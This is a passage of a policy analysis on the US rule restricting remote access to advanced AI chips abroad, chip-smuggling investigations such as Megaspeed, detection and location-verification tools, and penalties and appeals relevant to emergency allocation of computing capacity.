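The threshold is equivalent to 758 H100s, which on Epoch's figures were less than 0.004 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. With cooling, they would draw about one megawatt, whereas the Bureau's May 2025 guidance had directed exporters' attention to data centers above ten megawatts. WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low" and notes that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a license, under its allowance for low-volume orders. That allowance was 26,900,000 TPP per customer per year, or about 1,700 H100s. The comparison is imperfect because the allowance limited yearly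 shipments, while the new threshold limits the access that restricted companies have at any one time.

The Bureau describes its target as a "significant volume" of computing power, but TPP measures speed. A restricted company that rents 700 H100s for a year gets about 6.1 million chip-hours and stays under the threshold, while one that rents 800 for a day gets 19,200 and exceeds it. An allocation authority would also need to count chip-hours, because it would have to know how long it could keep the capacity.

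TPP can also be a poor guide to how useful a chip is. It doesn't account for memory, so the H200 has the same rating as the H100 despite having far more memory. The B300's high rating comes from its speed on 4-bit numbers. On 8-bit numbers it is about as fast as a B200, so a tenant doing 8-bit work would get little more speed from 223 B300s than from 223 B200s, but only the B300s would exceed the threshold.

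### What sellers and operators must find out

To show that it didn't know of a prohibited use, a company that sells chips or servers to a data center must be able to produce information about the data center's know-your-customer checks. Those checks must establish whether restricted persons directly or indirectly own or control any of the data center's customers. The threshold depends on where companies are headquartered, but the Bureau also wants information on ownership and control so that companies can't escape the rule by restructuring or spinning off businesses.

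Suppose a Texas server maker is about to ship 100 servers to Osaka, and the operator there declines to identify its customers because its contracts are confidential. The refusal is a red flag, export law's term for a warning sign that a supplier must resolve. Unless the server maker resolves it, the Bureau will presume that the company knew of a prohibited use. The server maker has to get the information some other way, apply for a license or cancel the sale.

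Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators' existing contracts may not entitle them to the information they need to answer. If the Osaka operator's contract gives it no right to the Singapore reseller's customer list, the operator will have to renegotiate.

A seller that ships chips without a license must also notify the buyer of the restriction. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the notice must state that using the chips for restricted companies above the threshold requires a license, and that whoever uses or transfers them for this purpose must obtain it. If each seller passed on the notice, a later owner would find it hard to claim not to have known about the restriction.

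The Bureau can also notify an individual company that particular items need a license because of an unacceptable risk. These "is informed" letters let officials act against a suspicious data center without rewriting the rule. Like a directive under the Defense Production Act, they are aimed at one firm, but they can only restrict a transaction.

### Existing rentals and recommendation systems

A data center that was already providing significant compute to restricted companies before 19 November has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license to continue. Applying by then is not enough, so an operator whose application is still pending would have to stop or risk violating the rule.

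The provision is unclear in ways that matter to those operators. WilmerHale observes that the provision doesn't identify which prohibition the license would lift or define "significant", although the Bureau seems to mean the 12,000,000 threshold. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says that important questions remain about which arrangements qualify for the 90 days.

An operator that continues without a license will "face future export restrictions". This wording suggests that the Bureau's main threat is to withhold the operator's next chips. That threat would matter much more to a cloud company planning to expand than to one about to close.

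The rule exempts any amount of compute that a restricted company rents for a "commercial recommender system", which is a system designed and used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. ByteDance, for example, could use 5,000 H100s in Osaka to choose which video each viewer sees next. If the same system also wrote captions for the videos, it would lose the exemption because it would be generating new content. The parties also have to report the arrangement to the Bureau.

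Recommendation work and model training can run on the same chips, so the exemption depends on what the tenant declares. An operator would struggle to distinguish a recommender from a similar system that also generates text. An allocation order that protected "medical work" from interruption would have the same problem.

### Licenses for five countries

The rule separately requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whatever their use. The Bureau considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. It will review applications case by case, weighing American security and foreign policy, the strength of the country's export controls and its cooperation with American enforcement. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Holland & Knight also lists a license requirement for the United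 Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions involving only preapproved entities.

Recipients with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt. A supplier would therefore normally need a license to send 16 H200s to a Malaysian hospital group, but could send 16,000 to Microsoft in the same city without one. § 744.24 would still apply if Microsoft then gave ByteDance access to 800 of those chips.

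The exemption depends on monthly reports. By the first business day of each month, the supplier must report the previous month's transactions, naming the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. The Bureau will gradually build a register of the chips American companies have brought into these countries, but the register won't show who rents them afterwards.

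### Does the Bureau have the power to do this?

The Bureau gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports, reexports and transfers of goods, software and technology. Renting out remote access to a chip does not obviously fit any of these. The Bureau's strongest answer is that it is controlling the export of the chip itself. A server maker that ships to Osaka is plainly exporting, and agencies have long restricted exports based on what the buyer will do with the goods.

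The Bureau's case is harder to make when the chips are already in Osaka. It can rely on its definition of a transfer as a change in end use or end user, which doesn't require the chips to move. But under its earlier advice the tenant didn't receive an item, so an operator could argue that it was still the end user and had only found a new customer. WilmerHale thinks the Bureau appears to be claiming broader authority in the rule, and that it is unclear whether the law supports every part of it.

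The Bureau's position looks weaker because it backed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would expressly extend export controls to remote access through cloud services. The House passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it will lapse unless the Senate passes it before this Congress ends on 3 January. A court could take the bill as evidence that Congress thought the Bureau lacked this power. The Bureau could reply that agencies often ask Congress to confirm powers they already have, to avoid a lawsuit.

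The Bureau's most contentious claim is that its 2023 control already covered some rentals, because it applies to chips "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. On this reading, a license was required if a restricted company was the exclusive or primary remote user of a data center, with more than 50 percent of its total compute. The Bureau says companies in violation should voluntarily disclose it.

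The two controls can give different results for the same hall. If the Chinese retailer uses 1,000 of the Osaka operator's 5,000 H100s, the arrangement exceeds the new threshold but does not meet the older test, because the retailer's share is only 20 percent. If a smaller operator has 100 H100s and rents 60 to the retailer, the arrangement is far below the new threshold but meets the older test, which an operator that checked only the TPP figure could miss.

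The wording of the 2023 control gives the Bureau of Industry and Security some support, since "for an entity" could include chips that a company buys to serve one rental customer. But the example in the Bureau's regulation is a Chinese cloud provider outside China, which would receive the hardware itself. The Bureau's guidance of May 2026 restated the control without mentioning rentals, and said it didn't require genuine data-center operators to stop using their chips "until further notice". An operator could reasonably have taken this to mean that its rentals were lawful. Morrison Foerster calls the Bureau's assertions about past deployments "contestable".

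There are signs of disagreement within the government too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. An agency doesn't normally tell the public that others wrote its rule, and WilmerHale takes the phrase as evidence of a split over whether to issue the rule at all. The rule is no less binding, but companies may wonder how generously the Bureau will grant licenses under it.

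The Bureau seems to have solid legal authority to restrict new shipments to a data center it knows will serve restricted companies. Its claim to authority over a change of tenant is plausible but untested, and its claim about rentals since 2023 is the weakest of the three. Congress could avoid this dispute by writing computing services into an allocation law, as it did for the Defense Production Act's allocation power in 1991.

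### How industry and host countries have responded

Law firms that advise the industry have mostly told clients to check their customers and contracts at once. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer considers the rule the Trump administration's most significant expansion of controls on advanced computing so far, and advises companies to estimate how much revenue they could lose. Katten offers some reassurance to data centers in allied countries, since they can still buy American chips. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and how linked sites are counted to be important topics for public comments.

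These firms sell advice on such rules and have little reason to play them down. Companies' actions are better evidence of the rule's effect. TSMC halted affected orders within a day or so, so at least the rule's foundry provisions had immediate consequences. Operators abroad have more time, and their response may not be clear until the 90 days end in February.

Malaysia was already moving toward closer supervision of data centers. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister had announced the week before that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. The American rule gives governments like Malaysia's another reason to supervise data centers, because the Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions or tighter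 export controls.

A week before the rule, the United States had extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule along with its trade truce with China. Chinese companies therefore kept one concession on hardware but lost easy access to rented chips. Replacing that capacity with Huawei's chips in other countries is also risky, because the Bureau warned in May 2025 that using those chips could violate US export rules.

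### What an allocation law could borrow

The most useful idea for an allocation law is a duty that stays with the hardware, because chips can pass from a cloud company to an investment fund and then to a lender within a few years. Congress could require anyone who possesses or runs more than a set amount of compute to accept emergency orders, and require each seller to tell the next owner about the duty. Officials would then not have to work out who signed the original purchase contract. The duty should fall first on the party that can reassign the chips, and on the owner only if nobody else is running them.

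The customer checks would also help. If the Osaka operator were in Ohio, its file on the Singapore reseller would already identify the retailer's subsidiary and its parent. An allocation authority would need to add only an emergency contact and a note of critical work. It could also adapt the presumption against data centers that won't answer, by putting tenants that refuse to describe their work at the top of the list for interruption. This would give them a strong reason to reply. Officials would have to be careful, because a small clinic that had overlooked a form would look much like a company with something to hide.

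An allocation law could also copy the rule on linked sites, so that an operator couldn't escape its duty by dividing its chips among several buildings. The law would probably need a much higher threshold. A 12,000,000 TPP limit could bind a firm with 334 B200s, but an official who needed 2,000 of them by the next day would want to start with larger operators.

The November rule does not require operators to put freed chips to better use. If the Osaka operator ends its contract with the Chinese retailer, it frees 576,000 chip-hours over the next 30 days. It complies with the rule whether it gives those hours to hurricane forecasters, rents them to an advertising company or switches the machines off. An allocation law would also have to require the operator to admit a particular user.

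The rule also doesn't apply to data centers in the United States. A chip in Virginia has not left the country, and a change of tenant there isn't a transfer within a foreign country, so § 744.24 doesn't stop the Chinese retailer from renting 800 H100s there. The monthly reports don't cover Virginia either, so the Commerce Department may soon have better records of the chips American companies send to Malaysia than of the chips they install in the United States, where the department has the power to allocate them.

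## Evasion, detection and penalties

An emergency allocation takes chips or computing time from one user and gives them to another. The firm giving up capacity may hide some of it, and the user hoping to receive it may exaggerate its need. The closest evidence on such cheating is how smugglers get chips past export controls and how oil traders exploited American price and allocation rules in the 1970s.

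### Six kinds of evasion

| Kind | Weakness it exploits | Example under an allocation order |
|---|---|---|
| Physical diversion | Officials lose sight of chips after delivery | A distributor sells servers meant for hospitals to a higher bidder |
| Concealed ownership | The rule depends on who owns a firm | A low-priority company orders through a front company |
| Splitting | The rule starts at a threshold | An operator divides its fleet among several small companies |
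| Relabelling | The rule depends on the declared use | A tenant describes advertising work as medical research |
| Moving capacity abroad | The law stops at the border | A cloud company sends its new chips to a foreign subsidiary |
| Inflated requests and hoarding | Shares depend on what claimants ask for, or officials can't see what firms hold | An agency that needs 4,000 chips asks for 8,000 |

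Splitting a fleet or sending chips abroad can be legal. A cloud company that ships 5,000 chips to its Irish subsidiary a month before an emergency breaks no allocation rule, so even a heavier fine wouldn't apply. Lawmakers have to write the rule so that such a move doesn't help the company avoid allocation, as the November rule did by counting linked data centers together. The other four methods usually require somebody to lie about a customer, a use or a quantity, and investigators can try to disprove the lie.

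### What is known about Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore neocloud, is under investigation in the United States. It began in 2023 as an offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia. Alibaba is its largest customer and lent it money in 2024, according to press reports relayed by UA.News in *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*.

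Megaspeed is under suspicion mainly because its reported imports exceed the equipment found at its sites. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, while Nvidia's checks of its sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) treats the remaining 50,000 as allegedly missing. The gap is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show where the chips went. Some could have been in storage or on their way to a site.

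The US government has confirmed much less. In a joint statement with the Commerce Department on 17 November, the Department of Justice (2026) gave this timeline:

- In 2024 the Commerce Department opened an investigation into possible export violations.
- In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive.
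- The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

The statement announced no charges, as Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) points out, and it referred only to criminal conduct that "may have occurred".

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia said in December 2025 that its own review had found no evidence of diversion and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. Nvidia had sold the chips, so its review carries less weight than an independent one would. Singapore's police are also investigating, though they have not said which laws Megaspeed may have broken.

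Other claims are less well proven. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Megaspeed's former chief executive helped send chips worth at least $7.5 billion to Chinese companies. The New York Times reported that a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, kept receiving large shipments for eight months after the "no sell" listing. Nvidia replied that the Commerce Department had given permission, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. If so, the shipments may have been legal, and the department would have to explain why it allowed them during its own investigation.

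Speedmatrix could import chips into Malaysia freely, but since July 2025 companies there have needed a permit to export high-performance American AI chips. Malaysia's trade ministry has never granted Speedmatrix a permit and is working with customs officers to find out whether any chips left the country, according to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*.

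Renting the chips remotely to Chinese customers appeared to be lawful until November 2026, so renting them to Alibaba is not itself evidence of smuggling.

### What prosecutors have charged and proved

According to the Department of Justice, prosecutors under the Trump administration have charged 17 people in six investigations into chip smuggling. The Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the largest case, in which an indictment unsealed on 19 March 2026 accuses three people of conspiring to divert US-assembled servers to China. Epoch AI identifies the manufacturer as Supermicro and values the servers at $2.5 billion. Prosecutors say that a pass-through company bought the servers and that brokers sent most of them on. The indictment gives a specific value, $510 million, only for servers that reached China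 in April and May 2025.

Several cases involve false destinations in Southeast Asia. A November 2025 indictment alleged a route through Thailand and Malaysia, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. On 1 October 2026, American authorities arrested a man accused of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China with papers for Malaysia and Singapore, El Español reports.

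Courts have tested few of these claims. Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions in 2024 and 2025 totals about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch attributes only one entry to a plea deal, the 1,776 H100s sold by a company called Hao Global, which make up 0.6 percent of the total. The rest are still accusations, though they may well be true, since prosecutors don't usually bring cases of this size without documents.

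Concealed ownership has also worked at the foundry stage, which has the fewest firms to monitor. Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. TSMC makes each chip to the customer's design, so it had far more information about these orders than a distributor has about a server shipment.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

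Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That figure is about 3 percent of the world's AI compute and a third of China's. The estimate excludes chips outside China that Chinese companies rent.

Epoch AI made two estimates and blended them. It started the first with the 282,000 H100-equivalents in alleged cases, reduced them for claims that might be false and chips that might never have arrived, and then scaled the result up for smuggling that nobody has noticed. A rough version shows how this works. If half the alleged chips reached China, and a quarter of all smuggling comes to light, the total is

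282,000 × 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 564,000

which is close to the median of 530,000 that Epoch AI got by drawing thousands of random values for each uncertain number.

The detection rate is mostly a guess, informed by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The estimate is about 176,000 H100-equivalents at a detection rate of 80 percent and 1.4 million at 10 percent. The Supermicro and Megaspeed allegations make up almost 90 percent of the list, so a finding that Megaspeed's chips were all accounted for would lower the estimate considerably.

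For the second estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in China's gray market by the number of chips each might sell in a year, and allowed for chips that bypass those sellers. The median was about 700,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI borrowed much of this method from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024 alone, with a median of about 140,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk later extended that work and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for the two years. The three results overlap, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they share many assumptions.

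Some evidence of evasion comes from marketplace listings and customs records. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though its researchers call the data patchy and likely unreliable. Epoch AI compared customs records in September 2026, and its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Countries often record the same trade differently, for instance by where goods were made instead of where they were last loaded, but it is hard to attribute the whole $3.2 billion gap to such differences.

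Smugglers seem very likely to have moved hundreds of thousands of chips, but the evidence is not enough to determine whether the total was two hundred thousand or a million. An allocation authority would have the same problem estimating how much capacity firms were hiding, because the cases it caught would not show how many it had missed.

### Oil that changed category on paper

After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, Congress required the president to control the price and distribution of oil. To keep prices down without discouraging drilling, regulators set a low price for "old" oil from established production and allowed a higher price for "new" oil. For much of the decade they exempted stripper wells, which averaged no more than ten barrels a day, from price controls. By 1980 old oil sold for less than $7 a barrel and exempt oil for more than $30.

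The barrels were physically alike, and only a seller's certificate showed which price applied. Some resellers bought oil certified as old, passed it through a series of companies that traders called a daisy chain, and sold it as new or exempt. A chain that relabelled 100,000 barrels in 1980 could make more than $2.3 million, and each company in the middle could claim that it had copied the certificate it received. Crude oil resellers grew from around a dozen before the controls to several hundred, and many never stored or moved any oil.

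Regulators responded by banning "layering", in which a reseller added a markup without performing a service that resellers traditionally provided. Auditors still had to trace each barrel's paperwork back through every sale, and many of their cases were unfinished when President Reagan ended the controls in January 1981.

The government recovered large sums, but the largest came from a producer with oilfields it could reach. Exxon paid about $2.1 billion in 1986, more than half of it interest, after courts found that it had sold old oil from a Texas field at the higher price. The trader Marc Rich's companies pleaded guilty in 1984 to charges over hidden profits on controlled oil and paid roughly $200 million. Rich had moved to Switzerland, never stood trial, and received a presidential pardon in 2001. Many small resellers had closed or had little money left.

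Computing time could be even easier to relabel than oil, because a chip can switch from hospital work to advertising work within a minute. Suppose a government reserves chips for hospitals at $2 per chip-hour while the market price is $10. A reseller that diverted 1,000 of them to the ordinary market for 30 days would make $5.76 million. Most of that profit would disappear if hospitals paid the market price and only received priority. Officials could also have the operator confirm each use with the hospital that declared it, instead of relying on the last company in the chain.

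### Why claimants ask for more than they need

Claimants can also cheat before they receive any chips. Suppose that operators can free up 6,000 chips, that agencies A, B and C each need 4,000, and that the government gives each agency the same fraction of the number it requests.

| Requests from A, B and C | Fraction granted | A receives | B receives | C receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000, 4,000 and 4,000 | 50% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
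| 8,000, 4,000 and 4,000 | 37.5% | 3,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 8,000, 8,000 and 4,000 | 30% | 2,400 | 2,400 | 1,200 |
| 8,000, 8,000 and 8,000 | 25% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Agency A gains 1,000 chips by doubling its request. B and C then have to double theirs to recover what they lost, and C does worst if it is the only one still requesting honestly. When all three have doubled their requests, each gets the same 2,000 chips as before, but officials see demand for 24,000 chips instead of 12,000 and couldn't tell if C's need really had doubled.

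Gérard Cachon and Martin Lariviere analysed this problem in *Capacity Choice and Allocation* (1999), which is about retailers ordering from a supplier with limited stock. One alternative they considered gives everybody an equal share, capped at what each requested, and splits any remainder equally among those who asked for more. If three agencies ask for 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 of the 6,000 chips, they receive 1,000, 2,500 and 2,500. The third agency would still get 2,500 if it asked for 10,000, so it has no reason to exaggerate. But the rule ignores how urgent each need is, and an agency could collect two shares by registering as two claimants.

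The Controlled Materials Plan avoided some exaggerated requests by giving each wartime agency a quantity after staff had examined its programs. Officials allocating chips could also take back any that stood idle for more than a day or two, and count an agency's past waste against its next request. That would discourage exaggeration, though an agency might run pointless jobs to keep its chips from appearing idle.

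Firms also hoard scarce supplies. Once the president designates a material as scarce, the Defense Production Act forbids anyone to accumulate more of it than they reasonably need, or to hold it for resale above prevailing market prices. The government used this power for masks and other medical supplies in 2020. A designation could cover boxed chips in a warehouse, but it applies less clearly to a developer that keeps 10,000 rented chips reserved in case it needs them, because the Act's hoarding section refers to materials, not services. The developer could also argue that spare capacity is a reasonable precaution during a shortage.

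### What each detection tool can prove

| Tool | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who last reported holding a chip | Whether the report is still true |
| Monthly sales reports | How many chips a supplier sent to each buyer | What the buyer did with them |
| Know-your-customer checks | Who a customer is and who appears to own it | Hidden owners and the real purpose of the work |
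| Power and network records | Whether a site is roughly as large and busy as its operator claims | Whose jobs are running |
| Inspections | That particular chips were in a building on one day | Where they are the next week |
| Location verification | That a chip is near a trusted server | Who is using it |

These tools work much better together. Comparing Megaspeed's imports with Nvidia's count revealed a possible shortfall. Separately, the imports would have looked like rapid growth and the count like a large, ordinary fleet. CNAS has proposed requiring firms to notify the government of exports and changes of ownership. These notices would build up the records a chip registry needs.

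*Power records* are useful inside the United States, where the November rule's monthly reports don't apply. One estimate is that 758 H100s draw about one megawatt with cooling, so an operator that declared 6,000 should draw about 8 megawatts. A meter reading of 13 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, would give an official good reason to visit, though the extra load might be ordinary servers. Network records can show heavy traffic to a customer's office, but encryption usually hides what the customer is doing.

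*Inspections* are hard to do often because the Bureau of Industry and Security has few people for them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau's resources as "extremely constrained". In September 2024 an American official visited Megaspeed's data center in Malaysia and found Nvidia equipment still in its boxes, according to *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, which relays a New York Times report. Officials worried that somebody could ship the equipment elsewhere after the visit, and suspected that other chips had already gone to China, but they had no conclusive proof.

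*Location verification* can check many chips without a visit. A trusted server sends a signal to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip from a server in Singapore takes 6 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 600 kilometers away. That rules out China but not Kuala Lumpur. A slow reply is weaker evidence, because network congestion can delay the reply even when the chip is where its owner says it is.

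Researchers at CSET, a policy center at Georgetown University, compared five kinds of location check. One of them, Jacob Feldgoise, told Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that only physical inspections and these timed signals were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The team simulated more than 10 million combinations of costs and smuggling rates, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signals did. That result depends on the team's assumptions about how often each method works. Feldgoise says the signals also have serious limitations, and he recommends inspections as a follow-up.

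IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a location verification system could cost less than $1 million, and recommends linking it to a central registry. According to Hardwareluxx's *KI-Chip-Exporte*, Nvidia will require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its existing tool, Fleet Intelligence, which covers more than 100,000 processors. The tool should help these companies prove to American inspectors which chips they have and where they are.

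Location matters less for allocation than for export control. Hoefer (2025) objects in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that a chip's position doesn't reveal who is using it. That often doesn't matter to an export investigator, because a chip in Shenzhen is evidence of a violation whoever uses it. But an official who has allocated a chip in Virginia to hurricane forecasting already knows where it is, and needs the operator's job records to find out what it is doing.

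Insiders may know more than any of these tools can reveal. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected because of their information, so a report that led to a $100 million fine could earn at least $10 million. The Senate has passed the bill, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Similar rewards could suit an allocation law, since an engineer who saw colleagues relabel advertising jobs as medical research would be a valuable witness.

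Slow investigations would be a greater problem for an allocation authority than for an export regulator. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and more than two years later the government had announced no charges. An operator that hid chips during a 30-day emergency would have returned to normal business long before then. The authority would therefore need job records and customer files that it could check within hours.

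### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make some of this checking compulsory for exported chips. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed on 3 December to include it in the annual defense bill, the last approval it needed for inclusion. The act will become law only if Congress passes the defense bill, as it has every year for decades, and the president signs it.

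The committee's version gives the Commerce Secretary up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad. The mechanism must let companies reliably verify whether anyone has illegally diverted a chip, as far as is practicable with techniques feasible on the day of enactment. It could use timed signals, but Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections and company attestations as alternatives. An attestation is a company's own word, so the law's strength would depend heavily on which method the department chose.

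The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chipmakers, called the tracking requirement "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it. Nvidia didn't confirm this when reporters asked, though its plans for Fleet Intelligence suggest that at least some of the tracking is practical.

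In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill allows "periodic" inspections but does not require surprise ones, so a company could remove or replace equipment before inspectors arrived. She admits she has no legal training, but the point is sound, and Megaspeed's boxed equipment illustrates it. The department could probably fix this in its regulations without new legislation.

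The Act would give an allocation authority little direct help. It covers chips sent to or transferred within foreign countries, so it would leave out those in the American data centers that the government can order to change their work. Officials would also lack live data on chip locations, because companies would keep that data and report only credible evidence of diversion, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill.

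### Penalties and the value of an order

A person who willfully disobeys an order under Title I of the Defense Production Act faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Congress set the maximum fine in 1950, and it is now at most about a third of the price of one advanced AI chip.

| | Defense Production Act, Title I | US export law |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum prison term | 1 year | 20 years |
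| Criminal fine in the statute | $10,000 | $1 million per violation |
| Civil penalty | None comparable | About $375,000 or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater |
| Maximum fine or civil penalty on one $70 million order for 2,000 chips | $10,000, or 0.014% of the order | $140 million |
| Other sanctions | Court order to comply | Loss of the right to export or receive US goods |

The Defense Production Act is somewhat stronger than the table suggests. A general federal sentencing law lets a court raise a criminal fine to as much as twice the offender's gain or the victim's loss. The government can also ask a court to order compliance, and a company that ignores the court risks much heavier penalties for contempt. Executives also face the threat of prison, which is serious even when the fine is trivial.

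A company also gains less by refusing than the order is worth, because the government pays for what it takes. The incentive to refuse comes mainly from the company's other customers. In Harbor's hall, the cloud company might be protecting a developer's $1.3 billion reservation, and a $10,000 fine would be very small by comparison. A civil penalty tied to the capacity withheld would be more proportionate. If the penalty were twice a market rent of $10 per chip-hour, an operator that withheld 2,000 chips would owe $960,000 a day.

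Even the large penalties for export violations may not always deter smuggling. Suppose a smuggler buys $100 million of servers and resells them for $150 million to $200 million, the markup Epoch AI describes, making a profit of $50 million to $100 million. If the chance of paying the maximum civil penalty is 25 percent, the expected cost is $50 million. The fine alone would barely deter the least profitable version of the scheme, so deterrence depends heavily on the threat of 20 years in prison. Many smugglers also trade through companies with almost nothing to seize, like the oil resellers.

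That weakness matters less for allocation because the government can address its orders to firms with assets. A large American cloud operator can't disappear overnight, and it will want government contracts next year. The small resellers and tenants that supply the false labels are the most likely to escape punishment.

### Does upstream control only move evasion downstream?

Control close to the factory seems easiest to enforce, because an inspector can examine a foundry's or chip designer's sales far more easily than the work of thousands of cloud tenants. Critics usually reply that buyers go around the controlled point, and the history of AI chips supports much of this objection. By February 2026, *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) described cloud access as the "path of least resistance" around hardware controls. The United States then had to write a rule for data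 centers too.

But moving evasion downstream can still make it slower and more expensive. Chinese buyers have paid up to twice the manufacturer's price for smuggled chips, often without the manufacturer's support. Epoch AI's central estimate is that they got about 3 percent of the world's compute this way. They would surely have bought much more if Nvidia could have sold to them freely. Huawei's alleged orders at TSMC are more worrying for anyone who relies on upstream control, because they suggest that front companies can defeat it at its strongest point.

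Enforcement further down the supply chain is also less difficult than the number of tenants suggests. Two schemes account for almost 90 percent of the compute in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. Investigators notice large schemes more easily, so the true share is probably lower, but watching the biggest intermediaries closely should still catch much of the diversion. CSET's researchers observe that each sale between the chip designer and the user creates another opportunity for smuggling. A rule that made large buyers account for the chips they resell would therefore cover many of the places where chips disappear.

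Someone evading export controls has to smuggle servers across a border and past customs officers. The servers may also carry a hidden tracker, which American authorities have reportedly put in some shipments. A cloud company that received chips under an emergency allocation to serve hospitals could divert them without moving them. To detect this, an official would need to check the company's job logs and make a few calls to the hospitals.

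## Review, compensation and responsibility for allocation decisions

Job logs can show whether an operator gave its chips to the hospitals named in an order, but not whether those hospitals should have come first or whether the official chose the right tenant to interrupt. American law gives a firm that disagrees with the official a fast appeal within the Commerce Department, but a tenant that loses its chips may not be entitled to compensation from anyone.

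### Who decides and what they must record

Rated orders can serve only programs that a cabinet secretary has determined in writing to be necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. According to Baker, the defense secretary decides for military programs, the energy secretary for energy, and the homeland security secretary for everything else, including civil emergencies. By March 2025 there were 50 approved programs, according to *Defense Production Act*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. An official who wanted chips for hurricane forecasts could probably rely on an existing disaster program.

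Under the Commerce Department's regulation, an allocation order must describe what the firm has to do, give start and end dates, and carry the secretary of commerce's signature. The firm therefore knows who is responsible and when its duty ends. But the order doesn't have to explain why officials picked this firm, or this tenant, over another.

A firm that objects to an allocation order can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security for an adjustment or exception. It must show that the order causes it exceptional hardship that others in its position don't suffer, or that obeying would defeat the purpose of the Act. If the Bureau refuses, the firm can appeal to an assistant secretary within 45 days, or within 15 days if the order is for emergency preparedness. The assistant secretary has five days to decide, or one day in an emergency case, and must give reasons in writing. The firm must obey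 the order in the meantime unless it gets written permission to wait.

One day is very quick, but it runs only from the appeal, so the Bureau could still cause a delay by taking a week to decide the original request. The displaced tenant would also struggle to use this procedure. The wording seems broad enough to let a tenant apply, but the order goes to the operator, and the tenant may know only that its job has stopped.

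### What a court could review

Federal district courts can hear disputes under the Act and issue injunctions. Baker found surprisingly little litigation, and most of the leading cases date from the 1950s. A firm could also sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside agency decisions that are arbitrary or exceed the agency's powers. An order signed by the president is harder to challenge this way because the Supreme Court has held that the president is not an "agency" under that law, though a court can still review whether he had the power to issue it.

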